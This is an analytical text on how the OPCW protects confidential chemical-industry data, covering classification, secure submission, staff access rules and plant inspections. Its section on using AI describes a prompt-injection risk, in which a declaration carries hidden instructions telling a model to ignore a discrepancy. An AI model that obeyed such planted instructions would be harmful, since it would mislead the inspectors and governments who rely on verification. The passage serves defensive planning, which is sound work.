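Who may receive confidential information depends on what they need it for, and its class determines only how carefully they must handle it. The Annex requires the Technical Secretariat to give every State Party the data it needs to be confident that the others are complying, including the initial and annual declarations. Foreign governments can therefore receive company information in a declaration classified as Highly Protected, the strictest class, and must then protect it accordingly.

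The treaty is less clear about how much other governments learn about an individual plant this way. The list of Schedule 2 sites that any State Party may request leaves out capacities and quantities. The Confidentiality Annex makes no such exception when it refers to the declarations, but it adds the words "in accordance with the provisions set forth in the Verification Annex". Those words could limit what other governments receive, or merely describe how each government files its declaration. The first reading would better protect a company that wants to keep its capacity secret from a foreign government.

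A low class does not open a document to everyone, either. An OPCW employee needs a work-related reason to see even Restricted information.

### Secrets that inspectors see by chance

Inspectors inevitably come across information unrelated to the Convention. An inspector on the way to check a reactor might pass a whiteboard with the recipe for a perfume ingredient. The inspector may not record the recipe in any form or pass it on, and must protect it as if it were Highly Protected unless the inspected government sets a different level. If such information reaches The Hague, by mistake or by agreement, the Technical Secretariat must classify it as Highly Protected, again unless the government chooses otherwise. The inspection report may contain only facts relevant to compliance, so it must leave out the recipe.

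The inspected government can also refuse to show secrets unrelated to the Convention, as long as it meets its treaty obligations. It may therefore reveal some unrelated secrets, by accident or to prove its innocence, and withhold others.

Whether information is relevant to an inspection has little to do with how sensitive it is. A plant's yield, the share of raw material it turns into product, is relevant to an inspection and valuable to a competitor. The inspector may record it if the inspection requires this, and the government can then mark it Highly Protected. But the inspector may not record the name of the company that services the plant's lifts if it has no bearing on compliance, even though disclosing it would do little harm.

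Cases in between have to be judged on the spot, and under the Policy relevance depends heavily on the circumstances. The ban on records also can't stop inspectors from remembering what they see. A ban on taking notes would have made work harder for the Monsanto engineer who played the spy at Luling, particularly with long lists of numbers, but a good chemical engineer can remember the order of the vessels. The OPCW has to rely on the inspectors' duty of secrecy to protect that kind of knowledge.

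### Five items from an invented plant

Suppose a small company makes 15 tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, the chemical from the Baltimore trial, and sells it to nine manufacturers of inks and dyes. The plant can be inspected because thiodiglycol is in part B of Schedule 2, where the limit for inspections is 10 tonnes a year. The Policy's examples suggest how to classify five items from the plant, although the company's government could classify them differently.

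The annual declaration gives the plant's capacity, its output for the year and the countries to which it exported. Protected would be a reasonable class for this information, because a rival could use it to guess how hard the company will bargain for its next contract, but not to copy its process. The government could leave the company's address unclassified, since it is presumably on the company's website.

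The process flow diagram is Highly Protected. It shows the main equipment and the order in which materials pass through it, which would save a competitor much development work. If the company only lets inspectors consult the diagram at the plant, the Technical Secretariat has nothing to classify, but the inspectors must still give what they saw the highest level of protection.

The customer list is also Highly Protected, because it shows the nine buyers and how much each one bought. A competitor could use it to make them all better offers. Inspectors may still need to see it to rule out diversion. A less precise statement, such as "most of the output goes to ink makers", would fit the Protected class better. If the same page lists customers for an unrelated product, the inspectors should not record those names.

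Samples and the results of their analysis are initially classified as Highly Protected. This applies even if the analysis finds nothing suspicious, because a sample can contain commercially useful information beyond what the inspectors were looking for. A bare statement that the plant contained no undeclared Schedule 1 chemical would be much less sensitive, so a lower classification might be enough.

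The inspection report's class is the hardest to predict. The Policy gives inspection reports as an example of Protected information, but a report that quotes the nine customers' purchases would have to be Highly Protected like its source. The inspectors could put those figures in an annex so that readers who don't need them can use the main text alone. If the government has not made clear how sensitive the information is, the inspectors must treat it as Highly Protected until they have asked.

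### The company's dependence on its government

The company in this example does not choose any of the labels. The Annex gives the State Party the power to designate information as confidential, and the OPCW's handbook describes the State Party's authority over the class as "ultimate". The company can tell its National Authority what it considers secret, and a helpful official will probably listen, as Reinsch promised American companies in 1997.

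The company risks its government choosing too low a class through carelessness or because it doesn't understand the business. The Director-General can help if there is no label, but needs the government's consent to raise a class it has already chosen. The company still has some protection, because the OPCW may not publish even unclassified information without the government's agreement. But the company will probably care more about what other governments and their officials do with the information, where the class makes a real difference.

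Governments may be more tempted to choose too high a class. A cautious label costs them little, while the OPCW bears much of the cost of protecting the document. In the OPCW's *Aplicación en 2009 del régimen por el que se rige el manejo* (2010), the Spanish text of an annual report on confidentiality, the Director-General thanked governments for sending fewer classified documents in recent years. He asked them to send fewer still, because handling and protecting them took considerable resources. The report breaks down the documents about verification that governments sent in 2009:

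| Class | Documents | Pages | Share of pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly Protected | 146 | 8,441 | 44% |
| Protected | 95 | 4,188 | 22% |
| Restricted | 155 | 3,491 | 18% |
| Unclassified | 589 | 2,884 | 15% |

Most of the documents were unclassified, but these averaged only about five pages each. Highly Protected documents averaged 58 pages and contained more pages in total than Protected and Restricted documents combined. About 85 per cent of all pages were in classified documents, compared with 77 per cent over the period since 1997. So even if governments were sending fewer classified pages than a few years earlier, the share they classified was not unusually small.

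This suggests some over-classification but falls well short of proving it. Detailed declarations are long and contain secrets. A few sensitive fields can put a whole document in the highest class, so the page count can greatly exaggerate how much of the content is secret. Determining how many labels were excessive would require comparing the documents with the harm tests.

Using a label to hide a violation would be a worse abuse, and the Policy forbids it. A government also may not use confidentiality to avoid its duty to demonstrate compliance or to keep other governments from receiving information the Convention entitles them to. A label alone would do little to deceive the OPCW, because the staff who check declarations can read classified ones. It would be more effective at hiding a violation from the public, because the government can withhold its consent to publication indefinitely.

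A government that wanted to deceive inspectors would more likely leave something out of its declaration, or refuse access to part of a plant by claiming it contained unrelated secrets. The Annex allows a government to take whatever measures it considers necessary to protect confidentiality, provided it still demonstrates compliance. Inspectors can therefore object that they have not seen enough, and the government must then find another way to satisfy them.

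The ban on misusing labels is harder to enforce directly. The Director-General can ask a government to lower a classification but cannot overrule a refusal. Other governments can demand an explanation or request a challenge inspection, but they may know less than the inspectors do, because the Technical Secretariat can remove sensitive details from a report before sending it to them. No State Party has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how the OPCW would handle a government that used commercial secrecy to hide a weapons programme.

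## How the OPCW stores, shares and releases confidential information

The hypothetical thiodiglycol plant's annual declaration, which its government might classify as Protected, has to go to The Hague, but its process flow diagram may be able to stay at the plant. The OPCW's Confidentiality Annex requires the organisation to request only the minimum information it needs and to remove as little confidential material from a plant as possible. Photographs, plans and other documents that inspectors need only for that site can be locked up there, much like the papers in the locked container at Baltimore, so they can't leak from the OPCW's headquarters. Once the declaration is in The Hague, its confidentiality depends on how the OPCW handles it and who else receives it.

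### Arrival in The Hague

Governments traditionally sent classified documents by diplomatic pouch, which could delay declarations and the planning of inspections. Since 2014 they have also been able to use an online portal, the Secure Information Exchange System (SIX). According to the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026), 69 States Parties had registered for it by April 2026. The OPCW had by then received 72 annual declarations about 2025, 42 of them through SIX.

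Each government may name up to four SIX users. Each user has a public key, which others use to encrypt files for that person, and a private key, which decrypts them. An official at the plant's National Authority would encrypt the declaration with the OPCW's public key, sign it digitally and upload it. OPCW staff would decrypt it with their private key and confirm by email that they had succeeded. Under the terms of use in the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2025), the OPCW becomes responsible for protecting the file once the upload succeeds. Users may send documents of any class, but must keep secrets out of the accompanying email, which SIX does not encrypt.

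Nearly a third of the roughly 90 governments that submit declarations use non-standard formats, including handwriting, according to the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a 15-member expert group. Staff then have to type in this information. Declarations range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages, so the work is slow and prone to errors. The OPCW also has an Electronic Declaration Information System, which should reduce the retyping if more governments use it.

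The OPCW keeps sensitive government data on computers that have no connection to outside networks (an "air gap"). Since SIX is online, staff presumably have to transfer each file to the isolated system. The air gap makes the data much harder to hack from the internet, but doesn't protect it from an employee with access to the isolated system.

### Who may read the declaration

The OPCW gives employees confidential information only if their work requires it, a principle known as need-to-know. Under the OPCW Policy on Confidentiality, rank alone does not give anyone access. A head of finance may be senior to the analyst who checks a thiodiglycol declaration, but has no reason to read it. In disputed cases, the Director-General decides who needs the information.

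The information's classification determines how formal an employee's permission to access it must be. Permission for Protected and Highly Protected information must refer to the employee's particular duties. For Highly Protected information, the OPCW must also specify the permitted access in writing, case by case. Only certain senior executives can authorize the staff they supervise to have access.

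The Policy requires the OPCW to record who has had access to each confidential item, with the date and time, and to audit its computer access records regularly. For Highly Protected items, the records must also show who has them now. If a competitor later obtains the plant's output figure, investigators can use the records to decide whom to question first, although the records cannot stop an authorised reader from memorising the figure.

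The OPCW must also store information in a form that hides which plant it concerns, as far as effective verification allows. It uses codes to do this. Someone who found a stray page might learn that a plant made 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol, but not which plant. This probably works better against outsiders than against competitors, who may know of only a few plants that make the chemical and could guess which one the page describes.

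### Controls on staff

Each job description in the Technical Secretariat specifies what confidential information the holder needs. The OPCW must notify a government at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities on that government's territory. The government can use this time to raise concerns about the employee, but the rule does not give it a veto. For inspectors, notice of their proposed designation counts as this notification.

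Every OPCW employee signs a secrecy agreement that lasts for the period of employment and five years afterwards. Five years is short for a manufacturing process that may stay valuable for decades. The Annex separately forbids former staff to disclose confidential information, with no time limit. Once the agreement expires, the OPCW would have to rely on this general ban, which would probably make a case against a former employee harder to pursue.

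Staff also may not pass information about a State Party's activities to anyone outside the Technical Secretariat, including their own governments. Managers must consider an employee's record on confidentiality in performance reviews. This is a modest incentive at best, because a careless employee whose mistakes go unnoticed will have the same clean record as a careful one.

### Copies, archives and audits

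An employee normally needs a senior colleague's recorded consent before copying a Highly Protected document. The OPCW must number the copies, record who receives them, and file or destroy any that are no longer in use. If a document goes missing, the OPCW must treat the loss as a possible breach of confidentiality.

The declaration may never reach the last stage, disposal. The Policy requires procedures for destroying documents securely, with witnesses and a record of what was destroyed, but it sets no maximum age for documents. Confidentiality labels also normally last indefinitely, so the declaration could still be stored and classified after the plant has closed. In 2026 the OPCW expert group found that the physical archives still held extensive undigitised paper records, which have to be guarded.

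The Policy requires the Director-General's annual report on confidentiality to estimate how many confidential items the OPCW receives, produces, stores and passes on. By April 2026, governments had sent the OPCW 2,588 documents through SIX, about 86 per cent of them classified. About 250 of the 2,588 arrived in the last year of that period. These figures understate the total because they exclude everything that governments sent by other routes and everything that inspectors brought back.

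The Office of Confidentiality and Security supervises the daily handling of confidential information. A separate unit, the Office of Internal Oversight, audits the system. But the Director-General supervises both the system and its auditing, and reports on the system to the States Parties every year. Governments therefore rely heavily on the OPCW's own account of how well it protects their secrets.

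### Who else can receive it

The OPCW distinguishes dissemination from release. Dissemination means passing information to authorised people within the OPCW, to the governments of States Parties, or to others who help carry out the Convention. Release means giving it to anyone else, such as another international organisation, a newspaper or a government outside the treaty. The approval needed depends on the recipient and the purpose.

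| Recipient | What the OPCW may provide | Whose approval it needs |
|---|---|---|
| All States Parties, routinely | Data they need to judge each other's compliance | No case-by-case approval |
| One State Party, for a particular purpose | Specific confidential information | The Director-General or a delegate, and the government concerned |
| An authorised laboratory or expert | The minimum needed for the task | The Director-General or a delegate, who must notify the government concerned |
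| An outside organisation | Confidential information it needs for its role under the Convention | The government concerned; otherwise, the Executive Council or the Conference must also decide |
| The public | Unclassified general information, or unclassified information about one country | The Director-General, plus that country's government if the information refers to it |

Laboratories and experts must also sign secrecy agreements. Before the OPCW gives classified information to an outside organisation, the Director-General must confirm that the recipient can protect it.

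The company does not appear in the last column of the table. If its government agrees to publish the plant's output, the OPCW does not need to ask the company. To prevent publication, the company has to rely on national law or the goodwill of government officials.

Routine dissemination matters most to the company because it needs no new consent. In 2025 the OPCW used SIX to send redacted declarations to 35 States Parties, in batches that go out twice a year. The Annex leaves unclear how much of a company's declaration other governments receive. The redacted batches evidently omit some of it, but the OPCW's updates on SIX do not specify what, so a company cannot tell from the updates whether its capacity figure is included.

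Some recipients also get more specific information. In 2025 the OPCW used SIX to send 44 States Parties notes about transfer discrepancies, which arise when one country's declared exports of a chemical do not match another's declared imports. The OPCW could hardly resolve a discrepancy without telling each government something about the other's trade.

The Convention allows the Executive Council to take a serious matter to the United Nations Security Council, which may need to see confidential evidence. If the evidence came from a government or refers to it, the Policy requires the Director-General to get that government's written consent before releasing it. A government may not withhold consent to avoid its obligations, but the Policy does not say what happens if it does. One could argue that a decision by the Executive Council would then be enough, but the wording does not settle this,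 and a government with something to hide would have a strong reason to contest that reading.

### The weak link

Once a foreign government has downloaded a batch of declarations from SIX, that government, rather than the OPCW, is responsible for protecting its copy. The government must handle the copy under its own rules, and the OPCW's logs and written permissions no longer cover it.

The Policy says that governments should generally protect OPCW information at least as well as their own national information of comparable sensitivity. They may use it only to exercise their rights and carry out their duties under the Convention, so an official who showed the thiodiglycol figures to a local manufacturer would break the rules. But a country that protects its own secrets poorly could meet the protection standard while protecting OPCW information just as poorly.

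The OPCW can ask a government how it handles the confidential information it receives. The government must answer, and may have to name the people who received the information. The Director-General could also request regular reports from every State Party. Under the Policy, a government's reply should at a minimum confirm that its standards are adequate. Although the OPCW inspects chemical companies to check their declarations, it has no right to inspect a ministry to check this confirmation, so it has to take the government's word.

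Sending batches of redacted copies to member governments is probably the weakest part of the system, because it puts a company's data in many more offices, whose security is bound to vary. A leak from the OPCW itself seems less likely but could reveal much more, since it holds the full declarations and inspection reports from many countries. Redaction limits what a government could leak without requiring the OPCW to supervise its members, which they would be unlikely to accept.

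### Using AI on confidential data

In March 2026 the OPCW expert group recommended an AI system that would turn declarations into machine-readable text, translate them and extract the data into a searchable database. Staff could then find transfer discrepancies and other anomalies more easily. The group also proposed a secure chatbot for tasks such as summarising documents and answering inspectors' technical questions. It pointed to similar work at the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, which already runs a chatbot on its own premises without an internet connection.

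Under the conditions the experts set, the system should work inside the OPCW's air gap, preferably on the OPCW's premises, though they would also allow a highly secure private cloud. It must preserve each declaration exactly as the government submitted it, including any obvious mistakes. A qualified employee would check the extracted data before approving the record. The system would log who validated each step and who later saw the data. The OPCW would tell States Parties how it was using AI. The experts suggested starting with a small number of declarations under close supervision.

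One of the three security risks the report identifies is data leakage, in which a model discloses confidential information in its answers or staff send such information to an outside company's model. An isolated system prevents the second kind of leakage, but isolation alone does not stop a chatbot from giving employees information they have no right to know.

Another risk is prompt injection, in which someone gives a model malicious instructions to make it misbehave. An air gap is only a partial defence, because the instructions could arrive in a file that staff bring in for legitimate reasons. A declaration, for instance, might contain hidden instructions to ignore a discrepancy. The expert group therefore recommended checking and cleaning the input and monitoring the system continuously.

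A third risk is model theft. If the OPCW trains a model on confidential declarations, someone who steals the model's weights (the numbers it has learned) may be able to recover some of the data. The OPCW would then have to protect the model as carefully as the declarations.

A good search tool also makes the need-to-know rule harder to enforce. The OPCW's classification rules already cover cases where two harmless-looking documents reveal a secret when read together. Combining documents this way is laborious at present because the files are a mixture of paper, poor scans and different languages, but an employee with a searchable database might do it in seconds. The expert group called for access controls based on each person's role, which would help if the software applied them to every answer. If it checked only whether an employee may use the chatbot, the chatbot might draw on a Highly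 Protected file that the employee could not open.

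## What inspectors may see inside a plant

A company's declaration reveals little about how its plant works, so most of the technical detail that could reach the OPCW would come from the few inspectors who walk around the site, read its records and write a report. Governments can influence who these inspectors are, and the Convention limits what they may see, which reduces what the OPCW could later leak.

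### Choosing the inspectors

A government can reject an OPCW inspector outright, though it can only raise concerns about most of the OPCW staff who handle its secrets. Under the Verification Annex, the OPCW must send every State Party the names and nationalities of its proposed inspectors. If a government objects to someone in writing within 30 days, that person may not inspect anything on its territory. The government may also withdraw its acceptance later, but not to change a team that the OPCW has already named for an inspection. Otherwise, a government with something to hide could delay an inspection by rejecting inspectors when they arrive.

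The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* requires the US President to give great weight to three concerns when deciding whether to reject an inspector: links to terrorism, conduct that would be a felony in the United States, and a risk to the country's national security or economic well-being. The third is broad enough to cover an inspector with close ties to a foreign competitor. A company cannot reject inspectors itself, and it normally learns their names from the notice of inspection, when its government can no longer reject them for that visit.

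### From the airport to the final report

India's National Authority writes in *Verification* that it replies to the OPCW within an hour of receiving notice of a routine inspection, tells the company who is coming and when, and sends escort officers ahead to help with preparations. The government must bring the inspectors to the site within 12 hours of their arrival in the country. In Britain, officials meet inspectors at the airport and open the inspection mandate, which contains the Director-General's instructions for the visit. They also check the team's equipment against the OPCW's list of approved devices, so no unexpected instrument should enter the plant.

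A company representative then briefs the inspectors. The briefing may last up to three hours, although the UKNA considers one hour usually enough. It covers the site's layout, its products, the basis of its declaration and any confidentiality concerns. Because the inspectors still know little about the process, the company has some freedom in how to explain it. The Indian guidance suggests a simplified flow diagram, which would normally leave out the exact temperatures and pressures that a competitor would want.

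The inspectors, usually two to four of them, may tour the site before they agree a plan with the company and its government escorts. They then follow the declared chemical from the delivery of raw materials to storage and waste treatment. They may also ask to see disused plants, laboratories, first-aid rooms and the fire station. They check first-aid rooms because a site that secretly made nerve agents would probably keep unusual medicines there. For similar reasons, they look for special air filters and detectors in laboratories and warehouses. They do not operate the plant's equipment, but may watch the staff do so.

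Next, the inspectors check the declaration against the company's original records, such as production logs, invoices, delivery notes and stock counts. For scheduled chemicals, they calculate a mass balance, which compares the amount the plant received or made with the amount it used, sold, lost as waste or still has in stock. A large gap could mean that someone has diverted the chemical. For the fourth category, they check only the total amount of organic chemicals the site produced.

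Within 24 hours of finishing this work, the inspectors write a preliminary report. The company and its escorts read the draft and can ask for changes if it contains mistakes or trade secrets. In Britain, the company must also agree to the report's classification, which gives it more influence than it has over the classification of its declaration. Before the inspectors leave, British officials check that the team has erased its hard drives and is not taking documents without the company's consent.

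The final report usually follows within two weeks. The inspectors' supervisors in The Hague may have asked for changes, so the UKNA advises companies to compare it with the preliminary version. The OPCW marks discrepancies in one of three ways:

| Mark | Typical reason |
|---|---|
| Gather further information | A minor error in the declaration, such as an old address or the wrong product code |
| Issue requiring further attention | A serious error or omission, such as a plant that the company should have declared |
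| Uncertainty | Inspectors could not complete the mass balance or did not see enough to rule out Schedule 1 chemicals |

The first two marks mainly lead to corrected declarations. An uncertainty is much more serious, because it suggests to every other State Party that the inspected country may be breaking the Convention.

### How access differs between plants

Among the plants that most companies run, Schedule 2 sites face the closest scrutiny. *Chemical Industry Inspections*, an Indian National Authority training manual for escort officers, describes a visit to a fourth-category site as usually "in the nature of a site tour". The manual is old, but the treaty rules behind it still apply.

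| | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Fourth category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Maximum inspection time | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Past declarations checked | Three years | One year | One year |
| Facility agreement | Normal | Optional | Optional |
| Access to records | Yes, for the purposes of the inspection | By agreement | By agreement |
| Access beyond the declared plant | Under the facility agreement or managed access | By agreement | By agreement |
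| Average inspector-days per visit, 2024 | 18 | 10 | 8 |

The time limits exclude the extra day for the report, and the two sides can agree to extend the limits. Inspectors could insist on working around the clock, but in practice they try to keep to the plant's normal hours, so a 24-hour inspection may include much less than 24 hours of looking at the plant.

Schedule 1 facilities get the least warning of an inspection. The OPCW has to give only 24 hours' notice before its inspectors arrive in the country, and the inspection has no time limit.

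The words "by agreement" give a company considerable power at the two less dangerous kinds of site. It can argue that a particular record would not help the inspectors, who have no automatic right to read it. But a company that refuses everything will struggle to show that its declaration is accurate, and its government may have to explain why.

### The bargain in paragraph 13

Paragraph 13 of the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex lets governments take "such measures as they deem necessary to protect confidentiality", provided that they meet their obligations to demonstrate compliance. The government decides what to protect, but it cannot decide by itself that the remaining evidence is good enough. Inspectors who are not convinced can record an uncertainty.

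The government's interests therefore differ somewhat from the company's. Both want to protect the company's secrets, but the government also wants a clean report. In Britain, government escorts may press a company that hides too much to show more, and the company could face prosecution if it keeps inadequate records or denies the inspectors sufficient access.

A facility agreement settles many of these arguments before inspectors arrive. Under the Annex, it must specify which areas they may enter and how they may use records, samples and instruments. In the United States, it must also list what is off limits. American law lets the company help prepare for the negotiations and, as far as the Convention allows, observe them. The company can thus explain in advance why a control screen is sensitive, when there is more time to find an alternative than there would be during an inspection.

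The agreement must also cover the drawings and other papers that stay locked up at the plant. A seal on their container would help inspectors tell whether anyone had replaced a drawing since their last visit. Inspectors can then compare the drawing with the equipment to see whether the plant has changed.

Other protections are simpler. The company can remove unrelated papers from an office, cover equipment, log off computers or switch off displays that show process data. It can admit only one or two inspectors to a sensitive room. It can also show them an invoice without letting them keep a copy. Under random selective access, the inspectors see only a few files or buildings, which they choose from a larger group. The company cannot know in advance which ones they will choose, but it may edit the chosen documents to hide unrelated secrets.

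The UKNA advises companies to use these measures sparingly, because inspectors who meet covered equipment everywhere may become suspicious and ask for more information. The escorts know the treaty and can suggest a less intrusive way to answer a question, and the company's own staff know what the answer might reveal.

The last protection is the rule that reports contain only facts relevant to compliance. An inspector who has seen a reactor's temperature should therefore leave it out unless it helps show whether the company is complying.

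### A hidden catalyst

Suppose that the invented thiodiglycol plant produces the chemical in batches using a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being consumed by it. The catalyst's identity is the company's most valuable secret. It is harder to withhold than a recipe for an unrelated perfume, because the catalyst is part of the process that the inspectors have come to check, but they do not necessarily need to know its name.

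Inspectors can check the mass balance, for example, without knowing what the catalyst is. Suppose the plant started the year with 1 tonne of thiodiglycol and made 15 tonnes. It sold 14.2 tonnes, lost 0.2 tonnes as waste and had 1.6 tonnes left. Both sides of the account add up to 16 tonnes. The inspectors can similarly compare raw materials with output to check whether the plant made only 15 tonnes.

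The company could combine several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it supports | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Batch records with the catalyst's name covered but its weight visible | The amount is too small for a main ingredient | The company may have falsified the weight |
| Purchase, stock and sales records | Raw materials, output and deliveries match | Some purchases or sales may be missing |
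| Production and maintenance logs | The reactor has no long, unexplained periods of use | A short production run may not appear |
| Waste records | The waste fits the declared process | Other waste may have left the site unrecorded |
| A walk through the plant and laboratory | There is no special equipment for highly toxic chemicals | Staff may have removed it before the visit |

The inspectors could choose batch records to examine from a numbered list, so the company could not prepare just a few convincing ones. If they still had doubts, the company might let one inspector read the catalyst's name but not write it down. Chemical analysis could provide further evidence, but might also reveal the catalyst.

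None of this would prove that the plant had never made a banned chemical. Even an honestly reported mass balance has some measurement error, and a 1 per cent error in the plant's output would be 150 kg. The covered name could also belong to an ingredient rather than a catalyst, although its weight and the amount left after each batch would make some false explanations hard to defend. The company could cheat more effectively by keeping the secret batches out of its records. It would then have to make its purchases, stocks, operating hours and waste agree with the false account, and suppliers and customers would hold some of the matching records.

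The evidence is therefore much more useful for exposing a careless company than one whose government is helping it to cheat. Covering a catalyst's name also doesn't guarantee that it stays secret, because an experienced chemist might guess the catalyst from the filters, storage conditions and waste.

### American warrants and data limits

The United States gives companies protections that the Convention does not require. Under its 1998 law, the owner of a site may refuse consent to an inspection "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government must obtain an administrative search warrant. A judge must issue it promptly if the government shows, among other things, that the site is subject to routine inspection and that the OPCW selected it by the proper procedure. The company normally cannot contest the warrant before the judge issues it.

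A company can therefore refuse entry to get an independent check on whether the inspection is lawful, but not to keep inspectors out for good. A company that obstructs an authorised inspection can face a penalty of up to $25,000 a day, and a person who knowingly obstructs one can go to prison for up to a year.

The law also controls who accompanies the inspectors. An FBI agent must join every visit, but employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the workplace safety regulator may not. So companies have less reason to fear that a chemical weapons inspection will be used to look for environmental or safety violations.

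Section 304 of the law, now 22 USC 6724, lists information that inspectors may not demand "unless required by the Convention". It covers:

- financial and pricing data
- sales and marketing data, except shipment data
- personnel, research and patent data
- data that a company keeps to comply with environmental or workplace safety rules
- people and vehicles entering the site, and people and private cars leaving it

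The American list of exclusions is probably less restrictive than it looks. In Britain, the UKNA tells Schedule 2 companies to have sales invoices, waste records and safety assessments ready, and to expect requests to see research facilities. Several of these seem to fall within the American exclusions. But an invoice also shows how much of a chemical the company shipped and to whom, and the company could black out the price. If inspectors needed a safety record to rule out a banned chemical, they could argue that the Convention required the company to show it, so the list mainly makes inspectors explain why they need what they ask for.

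The exemption for mixtures may matter more. American companies do not have to accept a routine inspection to verify a substance that contains less than 10 per cent of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80 per cent of a Schedule 3 chemical. This spares companies that make ordinary diluted products, but it also denies inspectors routine access to some mixtures that are mostly a Schedule 3 chemical.

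### What secrecy costs in verification

Confidentiality makes the most difference in the fourth category, which contains most of the world's declared plants. Companies in this category report broad product groups and production ranges, and do not have to name each chemical they make. They also report details such as the number of plants and whether any make chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. This protects their product lists but gives the OPCW little information for finding the most worrying sites.

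Inspectors cannot make up for this by visiting most of the plants. The OPCW's figures for 2024 show how unevenly it covers the categories:

| Category | Sites open to inspection | Sites inspected in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% |
| Fourth category | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |

At that rate, inspectors would need about 32 years to visit every fourth-category site once. If each site had the same chance of a visit every year, inspectors would visit only about one in four within a decade.

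The cap of 20 visits a year that Biden cited in 1997 makes this worse for countries with many plants. India received exactly 20 inspections of Schedule 3 and fourth-category sites in both 2014 and 2017. It declared 602 fourth-category sites in 2023, so visiting each of them once would take 30 years, even if inspectors used the entire allowance on them. Governments wanted such limits partly to protect confidentiality, but also to control costs and spread the burden fairly between countries.

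Inspections can arguably deter cheating without reaching every plant. A company that diverts chemicals cannot be sure it will escape a visit, and even a small chance of exposure may be unacceptable to its government. More detailed declarations would help the OPCW choose sites, but they would burden thousands of innocent companies and put more trade secrets in its files. This is a reasonable defence of the system as a deterrent, but a less convincing argument that inspectors would find a well-hidden weapons programme.

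The results of inspections are only partly reassuring. The OPCW recorded no uncertainties in its 200 industry inspections in 2024. However, eleven inspections led to issues requiring further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended that the declaration include more information. Three visits to fourth-category sites were unnecessary because errors in the declarations had made the plants look eligible for inspection.

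These figures suggest that inspectors can find mistakes despite the limits on access, and that secrecy rarely stops them from finishing their work. Inspectors record an uncertainty when something visibly prevents verification, such as missing records or a locked room. A false but consistent set of records might not produce one, so the absence of uncertainties does not show that every plant complied with the treaty.

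Inspectors can confirm that a company recorded an export, but not that the chemical reached the stated buyer. For that, the OPCW has to look for discrepancies in declared transfers. In the declarations for 2023, 567 of the 807 transfers above the declaration threshold (70 per cent) did not match. Most of these mismatches probably have innocent explanations, such as different ways of counting or a shipment that arrived in the new year, but with so many of them, a real diversion could be hard to spot.

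### The unused challenge inspection

Routine inspections cover only declared sites, so a country could hide a weapons plant from them by not declaring it. Challenge inspections are supposed to close this gap. They can last up to 84 hours, with a larger team that may work around the clock. Yet no country had requested one by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

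The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) reminded governments that the Technical Secretariat cannot start an investigation. Even if an inspector had strong suspicions about an undeclared site, a State Party would have to request the challenge inspection.

Critics can fairly argue that a threat loses force if nobody carries it out for almost thirty years. Governments may fear retaliation, or worry that an inspection would expose their intelligence sources and then find nothing. Managed access adds to the second worry, because a guilty country could shield enough of a site to leave the result unclear, then present the lack of proof as evidence of its innocence.

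The OPCW replies that governments have used other tools. It has sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Germany, Ukraine and Britain over the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals. These missions show that it can investigate difficult cases, but they do not fully replace challenge inspections, which could look for secret production before anyone used the weapon.

Some governments have not completed the basic preparations either. By the end of May 2025, 51 States Parties had not named an airport or other point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had provided no information about radio frequencies. Twenty had given either no visa information or information that did not apply to the inspectors' United Nations travel documents. These gaps could waste time when a country may get only 12 hours' notice.

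American law creates a more serious obstacle. If the owner of a site refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that a violation has occurred or is occurring. The accusing country may have only secret intelligence that it does not want to show to an American judge. The Verification Annex provides some basis for the warrant, since it lets governments take account of their constitutional rules on searches, though not to conceal a violation.

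Another part of the law, which lets the President refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, is harder to reconcile with the treaty. Van Ham, van der Meer and Ellahi (2017), in *Chemical Weapons Challenges Ahead*, describe the Convention's short-notice inspections as having "no right of refusal". If a President used this power, other governments could cite the American example, a risk similar to the one Bailey warned about in 1997 with search warrants.

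## Chemical samples and the secrets they can reveal

Managed access lets a company cover the name of a catalyst in its batch records, but the company cannot remove the catalyst from a reactor sample. A spoonful of liquid from a working plant may contain the product, leftover raw materials, solvents, by-products and intermediates (compounds that form partway through a process and then react further). A competitor's chemist who identified them all could reconstruct much of the process. A laboratory can also analyse a stored sample again years later with better instruments, whereas an inspector may forget what a control screen showed.

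Even in a nearly pure product, impurities and isotope ratios (the proportions of lighter and heavier atoms of the same element) can help to show how a sample was made and whether it came from the same batch as another. An expert group on chemical forensics is studying these traces (OPCW, 2025). The group is interested in warfare agents, but similar methods could in principle work on a company's product.

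The OPCW wants samples to learn what a vessel contains, much as a competitor would. In the OPCW's *Report on Schedule 2 Sampling and Analysis Start-Up Period* (2008), the Director-General points out that inspectors cannot tell this by looking at the vessel, and that records cannot establish it with certainty.

### How the instrument works

Inspectors analyse samples at a plant mainly with a gas chromatograph joined to a mass spectrometer, according to *Chemical Analysis in the Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a presentation by Gregg, a head of the OPCW Laboratory. The chromatograph vaporises a tiny amount of the sample, and a stream of gas carries the vapour through a long, thin tube coated on the inside. The compounds in the mixture separate because some cling to the coating more than others, so they come out at different times.

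The mass spectrometer then breaks each compound into electrically charged fragments and measures their masses. Most compounds break up in a characteristic way, so a computer can help identify them by comparing their fragment patterns with a library of known ones. The time a compound spent in the tube, converted to a standard scale called the retention index, provides another clue, which is especially useful when related compounds produce similar fragments.

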